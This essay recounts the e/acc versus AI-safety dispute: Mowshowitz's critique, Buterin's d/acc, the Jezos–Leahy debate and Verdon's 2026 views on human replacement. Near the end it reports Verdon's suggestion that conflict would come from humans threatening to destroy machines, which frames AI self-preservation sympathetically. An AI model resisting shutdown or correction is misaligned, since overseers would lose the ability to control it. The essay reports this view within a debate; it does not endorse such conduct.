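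His example of a prominent offender was Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and the first venture investor in OpenAI. Khosla had been angry since the board fired Altman. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* excerpts an op-ed in which he blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and said it could have delayed enormous benefits such as free doctors for everyone. Mowshowitz wrote that Khosla was missing the point "on every level", and in particular had failed to understand that Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI supported nuclear power as strongly as Khosla did.

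Khosla does seem to have thought of nuclear power as a precedent. Days later, according to Beltran (2023), *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead*, he told a Fortune conference that every powerful technology carries risks, and gave nuclear technology and biotechnology as examples. He thought the doomers should worry about China instead. Mowshowitz's reply rules out the explanation that his side is simply afraid of new machines, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is different. To show that, he must also claim that an AI disaster could leave nobody to learn from it, whereas engineers can study a reactor accident and build a safer reactor. Khosla's examples don't obviously favour haste either, since governments license reactors and restrict work on dangerous pathogens.

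### The argument outside Silicon Valley

Mowshowitz warned accelerationists that they were "in for a rude awakening" when they left their part of Twitter. Their opponents would then be politicians and voters, who strongly dislike even the more reasonable e/acc positions, instead of libertarians with one reservation.

Mowshowitz illustrated this with what he called perhaps the first high-level mention of the movement. The speaker was very probably Gina Raimondo, then the US Secretary of Commerce, whose remarks appear in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. Raimondo described a view in Silicon Valley, "this 'move fast and break things,' effective acceleration", and said the country could not embrace it with AI because "it's too dangerous". She was not hostile to AI, and in the same remarks promised not to let China catch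 up. But she used e/acc's name as shorthand for recklessness, which was the sort of reception Mowshowitz expected.

As a forecast, the warning understated how far an unpopular group can get by joining a popular one. By March 2025, when Erik Davis published *God is a Fiery Accelerant* in Burning Shore, technological accelerationists were part of Donald Trump's governing coalition. Davis had wanted to argue that the alliance would fall apart because the partners' values clashed so badly, but he concluded that this hope was a delusion. Accelerationists had gained influence without needing to win over the public, and Mowshowitz's own remark about the two parties had allowed for something like this.

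### Several positions under one name

Near the end of the post, Mowshowitz argued that e/acc had become so loud by "combining several exclusive positions into one label", held together by dislike of the supposed other side. He expanded his list of these positions on 7 December. He considered some much more reasonable than others, and believed that most people using the label held one of the reasonable ones.

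The movement's own statements support Mowshowitz's view. Jezos and bayeslord welcomed minds that might replace ours. One LessWrong reader passed on a defence of e/acc that relied on markets to keep humanity alive. Andreessen wanted growth, and bayeslord also feared a world government. A person could easily hold the last two views together, but the positions conflict over human survival. Someone who trusted markets to protect people, or who wanted growth so that people could live better, would have to stop supporting acceleration if AI were sure to kill everyone, whereas the *Notes* give Jezos and bayeslord no clear reason to.

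Others noticed that the e/acc label was growing broader. Studio Dirt joked that e/acc might need a plan for "the accelerating bloat of its namesake label", and imagined Grimes designing her own variant. *Unpicking Extinction*, a LessWrong post that tried to sort out what people on X were saying about human extinction, distinguished apparent complacency about extinction from the idea that AI is the next step in human evolution. Its writer thought the second idea was not very developed and not unique to e/acc.

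Mowshowitz advised people with a reasonable position to drop the label, state the position and give their reasons. He wanted anyone who did share Jezos's values to say so openly. This is good advice for people who want to be understood, but it is less attractive to those who want a large audience, since a founder who writes three careful paragraphs about drug approval will reach fewer people than one who adds "e/acc" to a profile. Most political labels cover people who disagree, which is a large part of their use. This one was unusually harmful because the disagreement was so large. By Mowshowitz's figures, around 15% of its users accepted human extinction, and the others made that group's support look larger by sharing the label.

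### Buterin's alternative

Mowshowitz did not want technologists to become pessimists. He praised "My techno-optimism", an essay that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had published in late November in answer to Andreessen's manifesto. Mowshowitz called it a "promising potential path forward, from a credible messenger". Buterin agreed that technology had done immense good and that delay does harm, but held that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He argued that some inventions make the world better much more reliably than others, that some protect against the harm that others do, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead people to choose these inventions.

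Vitalik Buterin called his position d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software. CryptoSlate reported that he gave an important role to cryptography and blockchains, which he expected to protect privacy and reduce dependence on central authorities. His essay was well received. Roberts (2023) headlined his article *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*.

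Buterin explained the reasoning behind d/acc further in a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He suggested that geography shapes politics. An island protected by the sea can be free, open and interested in trade, while people on an open steppe must conquer or be conquered. Defensive technology would give everyone protection similar to what the sea gives an island.

Buterin also described how fast AI could concentrate power. If one laboratory's AI is twice as capable as another's and both double every year, the leader will still be twice as capable in ten years. But if each system's growth rate rises in step with its capability, because better AI is better at improving AI, the lead widens. Two systems that start at 2 and 1, growing at first at annual rates of 200% and 100%, reach 10 and only 1.7 after about five months, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. In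 Buterin's worst case, a single discovery lets whoever makes it first pull away from everyone else at once. Jezos and bayeslord had relied on competition to prevent central control, but by this arithmetic a fast enough race could leave one winner in control of everything.

Mowshowitz hoped that d/acc would allow the two sides to trade. He wrote that he had already tried to make "a trade offer" and had got back "a further declaration of ad hominem internet war". The post does not set out the terms, but he also regretted losing the accelerationists' voices on the many issues outside AI where he agreed with them. He presumably meant for the two sides to campaign together on those issues and treat the most powerful AI as an exception. That would suit an engineer who likes technology in general, but it would exclude the most powerful AI, which was what Jezos most wanted.

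D/acc did not satisfy everyone worried about AI either. In a later LessWrong discussion, a reader asked several people to summarise d/acc in a paragraph without looking at one another's answers, to see whether a 10,000-word essay contained one idea or a collection of them. Another objected that d/acc could not unite people who think speeding up good technologies is not enough and that someone must also slow or pause the dangerous ones. A participant who had praised the attempt replied that he had never said it succeeded.

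### The tone of the post

Mowshowitz wanted more nuance and civility, but he was not always nuanced or civil himself. He described e/acc as "the pro-technology incarnation of Lawful Stupid" and said the same of Andreessen's manifesto. The term is a role-playing game joke about characters who follow a principle so rigidly that they behave like fools. He called the conduct of people like Khosla "obscenely unacceptably rude and low". In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, he described Jezos's Twitter persona as "lying, trolling, raging", followed by a censored noun.

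Mowshowitz had been provoked, since Andreessen had compared slowing AI to murder and, by Mowshowitz's account, things had become much worse in the past month. He repeatedly exempted the majority of accelerationists from what he said about their founder. But these moderates were the readers he most needed to persuade, and they had to read that their label was stupid before they reached his courteous advice to give it up. "Waluigi" and "decel" have a similar drawback because both are used to explain why someone holds a view instead of answering it.

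Mowshowitz had a friendly audience on LessWrong, where one reader was often amazed by the effort he put into his regular posts and ranked him among the site's most valuable contributors. Another, who could not stand Twitter, was glad to have a summary of the arguments there. The reader who thought bitterness had led Mowshowitz to misread Jezos said that personal attacks irritate both sides so much that discussion stops. "Polarization is the mind-killer", the reader wrote, adapting Yudkowsky's saying about politics. A simpler explanation for any misreading is that Mowshowitz saw Jezos at his most combative in tweets, though the *Notes* had been available for more than a year.

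The worry grew over the following weeks. Under Mowshowitz's post about the Leahy debate, a reader warned that a tribal, culture-war dynamic was "slowly beginning to set in on our end as well", and could damage the community's judgement and future AI policy. The reader proposed that people worried about AI should publicly correct bad arguments against accelerationists as readily as bad arguments against themselves. Another reader wanted only calm, polished spokespeople to appear in public, and cited the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television and helps to doom the world. A third reader downvoted that comment "in the spirit of pointing out local invalidities", on the grounds that a film is not evidence.

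## The debate with Connor Leahy and the dispute up to 2026

Mowshowitz wanted Jezos to defend his views against a serious opponent. But according to the post, Jezos had turned down the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and withdrawn from a debate with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He had then agreed to debate Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and a prediction market gave that debate an 83% chance of happening.

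The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate between Beff Jezos and Connor Leahy on 3 February 2024, under the title *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. It lasts nearly three hours.

### Fighter jets, puppies and dice

Leahy began by asking whether people should ever ban a technology. They spent about fifteen minutes on this question, going by MLStreetTalk's chapter list. Jezos eventually said it was possible, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, notes on LessWrong by a viewer who leaned slightly towards e/acc. This was a large concession for an accelerationist, because anyone who grants it must then argue about which technologies are too dangerous and how to tell.

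Leahy then tested whether Jezos's devotion to growth had any limit. Jezos had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, so Leahy asked whether it should want empty space to collapse into a lower energy state. Some physicists think such a collapse may be possible, and it would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. "Holy mother of bad faith," wrote the viewer. A LessWrong reader thought the question was fair, because Jezos claims to get his values from Crooks's relation, and the exponent in that formula does not depend on what people value.

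The answer depends on a distinction that Jezos blurred. Free energy, in its usual form, is

F = U − TS

where U is a system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. The reader who defended the question thought Jezos should have said that he wanted to use free energy up as fast as possible. On that version, a collapse looks attractive. But someone who wants civilisation to capture free energy has every reason to prevent a collapse, since nobody would be left to capture any.

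In another exchange, Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship, and Jezos replied that evolution had made people like friendship. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer saw no confusion, and there was none if Jezos was only explaining why people like friendship. But if he meant that people should therefore care about growth instead, he was confusing the two. One of Leahy's supporters thought Leahy should have explained this right away, so that the audience could see the mistake.

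Leahy also asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open to everyone, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. He later explained that before arguing about whether AI is dangerous, he asks whether the other person would agree to keep it closed if it were. If they say no, he sees no point in discussing the danger, because nothing they learn about it would change their mind about openness. Leahy admitted that this method fails when someone takes 20 minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

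It also made the debate hard to follow. Leahy said his real concern was whether civilisation could handle powerful technology at all, and that AI was only the most pressing example. The first direct argument about AI seemed to come after two hours and forty minutes of abstractions. Leahy said that if you keep rolling dice, and never stop or remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death".

The arithmetic supports Leahy if the risk stays roughly constant. A civilisation that runs a 0.1% risk of destroying itself every year has a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk were instead 10% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 81%. Leahy's argument is therefore strongest as a case for working deliberately to remove sources of risk.

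Jezos agreed that institutions should improve, but thought that "right now it's far too early" for AI policy. When Leahy asked how he would know when it was time, Jezos had no answer, and Leahy shouted that he didn't have a plan. The viewer sided with Jezos, saying that nobody needs a plan for overpopulation on Mars either. A reader replied that Mars can't currently support anyone, so even one settler would be too many. In the reader's version, everyone is already on the way there, and someone who asks about oxygen is told that they will figure it out on arrival.

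Another reader defended Jezos better than he had defended himself. In his paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys whoever invents it. The reader pointed out that nobody has drawn one since the Industrial Revolution began and that technology has done a great deal of good, and concluded that it is sensible to carry on. This argument at least uses evidence, but every surviving civilisation would see a clean record, because one that had drawn a black ball would have nobody left to consult it. Near misses are more informative, and Leahy mentioned two from the Cold War.

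### Mowshowitz's three Jezoses

Mowshowitz wrote 80 notes on the recording and decided that Jezos came across as more than one person. He liked the first, whom he called "Actually Based Beff Jezos". This Jezos was keener on technology and growth than Mowshowitz was, but closer to his views than most people are. He would also "talk price", meaning that he argued about how much caution was worthwhile instead of rejecting it altogether. Mowshowitz thought that he, Leahy and this Jezos had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works, and that Jezos had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which had no good answer.

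The second Jezos was civil but slippery. He would say something reasonable, then something much stronger that Mowshowitz thought false, and then return to the reasonable claim, a manoeuvre known as motte and bailey. He would say that "all we are saying is" some modest thing, though he plainly said more a few minutes earlier or later. Mowshowitz could not work out whether Jezos revered civilisation as he revered his thermodynamic god, because Jezos's answer kept changing.

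The third was the abusive Jezos of Twitter, who stayed away from the debate and returned as soon as it was over.

The debate weakened the charge that Jezos would accept human extinction. He accepted that some technologies may need banning and briefly admitted to having values besides free energy and growth, which does not sound like indifference to whether everyone dies. A LessWrong reader who agreed with Leahy about nearly everything offered a different explanation from the one in Mowshowitz's original post. The reader said that Nick Land had faced the conclusion that everyone would die and called it good, whereas Jezos "wouldn't even look". Leahy apparently had the same contrast in mind when he compared Jezos to a Fisher-Price Nick Land, after the maker of toddlers' toys. On this reading, Jezos had never worked out where his principles led and would probably dislike the answer. That fits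 his evasions in the debate better than the idea that he knows where they lead and is pleased about it.

### The quarrel afterwards

Both men said the discussion had been good. Jezos then accused Leahy on Twitter of grandstanding, invited Yudkowsky to debate him next, and claimed that Leahy had called for violence.

Leahy had been arguing that society has to limit competition, and used violence between individuals as an example. Mowshowitz went back to the transcript and found an ordinary account of the social contract, in which people agree not to kill one another and the state enforces the agreement, so that they can settle disputes with words. He thought the wording was a tactical mistake. He noticed that Jezos had said the same at the time without seeming worried, which is good evidence that the later alarm was for show. Still, one of Leahy's firmest defenders on LessWrong was embarrassed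 by a "headshot comment", apparently the same remark, and thought it rude to use a thought experiment that could sound like a veiled death threat.

The readers who feared a culture war were therefore worried about Leahy as well as Jezos. One disliked Leahy's combative public persona and doubted that it would help. Another wanted him to stop doing these debates, and wrote, "Beff won the debate, even though his arguments sucked." This reader called Jezos a "world-class propagandist", said that the LessWrong habit of patiently looking for cruxes would not work against him, and suggested that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, debate him instead. Someone else did not think Jezos worthy of debating Bengio. The discussion's only evidence of what undecided viewers thought came from the note-taker, who thought less of Leahy after the debate but had not changed their opinion of AI risk.

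Mowshowitz was glad to have studied the debate once and saw "no need to ever do it again".

### How the forecasts turned out

Mowshowitz's December 2023 post contained two predictions about how long e/acc would last. Alexey Guzey, founder of the research non-profit New Science, expected it to be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz expected accelerationists to switch to a different label within a year.

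Both were wrong about the name. In November 2025 *The Accelerationists*, an episode of the AI podcast series The Last Invention, featured Jezos alongside LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. On 25 March 2026 Verdon debated Buterin in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which set e/acc against Buterin's d/acc. Andreessen's firm, a16z, ran the recording again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* These appearances show that Verdon still had an audience, including at a firm whose co-founder had called him a patron saint. They are poor evidence about the thousands of people who once had "e/acc" in their profiles, and Mowshowitz may have been right that many of them would move on.

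The accelerationists' arguments had improved by the time of The Last Invention's episode, in which they treat humanity's risks as an investor treats a portfolio. AI adds one risk but may lower the total by reducing the others. This addresses Leahy's dice analogy, because AI would remove bad faces from the dice as well as adding one. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the size of each risk. Verdon's favourite example is an asteroid, but one as large as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in a hundred million years. Delaying AI by 50 years would therefore add a risk of about one in two million, and hardly anyone on either side thinks AI is that safe. The portfolio argument works only for a danger that is both likely and soon, such as an engineered pandemic, and AI could make that danger worse.

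Buterin and Verdon at least shared a fear of concentrated power. According to a16z crypto's notes, they discussed it along with open source, "local intelligence" (AI that people run on their own machines) and whether anyone should slow AI down. Verdon returned to all of these topics a few months later.

### What Verdon says about human survival

Verdon's fullest recent statement is an interview on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, released in July 2026. They recorded it at Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference venue in Berkeley, for a documentary, and Hsu joked that they had barricaded the door against the doomers. Hsu was a sympathetic host who believes something will have gone very wrong if an "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future. But he did ask the other side's main question, which was what Verdon would say to people who are attached to their ape bodies and for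 whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity.

Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution selects for creatures that want their genes and ideas to last. But he thought people should look at this process impartially, from the outside. He still wanted a morality that ignores what a mind is made of, and he was interested in teaching people and machines to let each other persist.

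Verdon described the choice in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, in this case how much our descendants would reveal about us. Suppose a trait comes in two versions and has a 1% chance of switching in each generation. After 100 generations, a descendant has the original version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the descendant's version reveals almost nothing about the original. Verdon said that people who refuse to change keep what they are but "progressively become low fitness and die out". The alternatives are to change our biology quickly, perhaps with AI's guidance, or to merge with machines. He expects all of these to happen, along with the emergence of machines "completely unanchored from humans", and says he is at peace with them.

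This scheme does include the loss that Hsu asked about, since machines with no connection to us would preserve nothing of us, but Verdon gives it no special weight. Later he multiplied the energy a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt to get its total intelligence, which he called "the ultimate good". The *Notes* had avoided choosing between consciousness and intelligence, but here he chose intelligence. A future without people could easily score higher on that measure than one with them.

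Mowshowitz's phrase "fine with that" has held up fairly well if "that" means being gradually replaced. But he was wrong to write in his heading that Jezos expects his own programme to kill everyone. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", and he thinks slowing down would kill people. He says that present AI systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, and that a war between humans and machines would come from people threatening to destroy the machines. He hopes for symbiosis, longer lives and cleverer humans, and would upload his own mind. His claims about what will happen could be mistaken, so there is something factual to debate with him, contrary to what Yudkowsky had thought.

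Verdon also still has more values than his theory allows. When rationalists ask him why he wants to maximise suffering, he replies, "What is suffering?", because physics contains no such quantity. He considers pleasure and pain a "biased and noisy estimator" of whether a creature will persist, so he would rather maximise persistence directly. This is the step from "is" to "ought" that Leahy had suspected in the exchange about friendship. Yet in the same interview Verdon urges people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. He also says he would rather die than live under a world government with a monopoly on AI, a preference that persistence alone can't explain.

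### What he says about his critics

When asked what he tells a worried person at a party, Verdon said that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder, then laughed it off. He called doomerism a "hyperstitious mind virus". Hyperstition is a term from Land's circle for a belief that makes itself come true, and Verdon had already made this argument about pessimism to Fridman. It has some historical support, because fear of AI helped inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he doesn't apply it consistently, since he also imagines a world that slowed down being wiped out by an asteroid because people had convinced themselves that they didn't need to think about asteroids.

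Hsu raised the best objection of the interview when he said the doomers would accept as much variance as they could get, as long as someone kept the risk of disaster very low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because cutting the extremes also removes the breakthroughs. But people make that trade all the time. Verdon compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and let their wealth compound, but such investors avoid any bet that could lose them everything, because they would have nothing left to compound.

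He was more generous about people than about their ideas. He agreed that most doomers mean well and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person who trusts others too much. He said he had come to Berkeley for a "synthesis". His views on policy had also changed a little. He had once wanted no central control at all, but now thought some balance was right and that AI might one day need light regulation, though none for now.

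Verdon's account of the persona largely confirms what Mowshowitz had guessed from the debate. Jezos was an "instrumental character". Because Twitter rewarded extremes, Verdon took the position directly opposite the prevailing one, whatever he himself thought, and found that a hundred quick tweets a day reached far more people than one careful argument. This makes the tweets much weaker evidence of his beliefs, and Mowshowitz had based much of the extinction charge on them. It also supports the complaint about rhetoric, because Verdon was deliberately giving his followers a cruder view than the one he held.

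Verdon thinks the movement's tone worked. "We won, right? At least for now," he said, pointing to the Trump administration's AI policy, though he allowed that the trend might be reversing. Mowshowitz had predicted that the movement's manners would badly damage it. Neither man has shown that the tone made the difference. The administration had other reasons to favour deregulation, including rich backers in the technology industry. When it clashed with Anthropic over the Fable and Mythos models in the week of the interview, Verdon blamed Anthropic for dwelling on cyberweapons, and nobody at the interview suggested that e/acc had anything to do with the clash.
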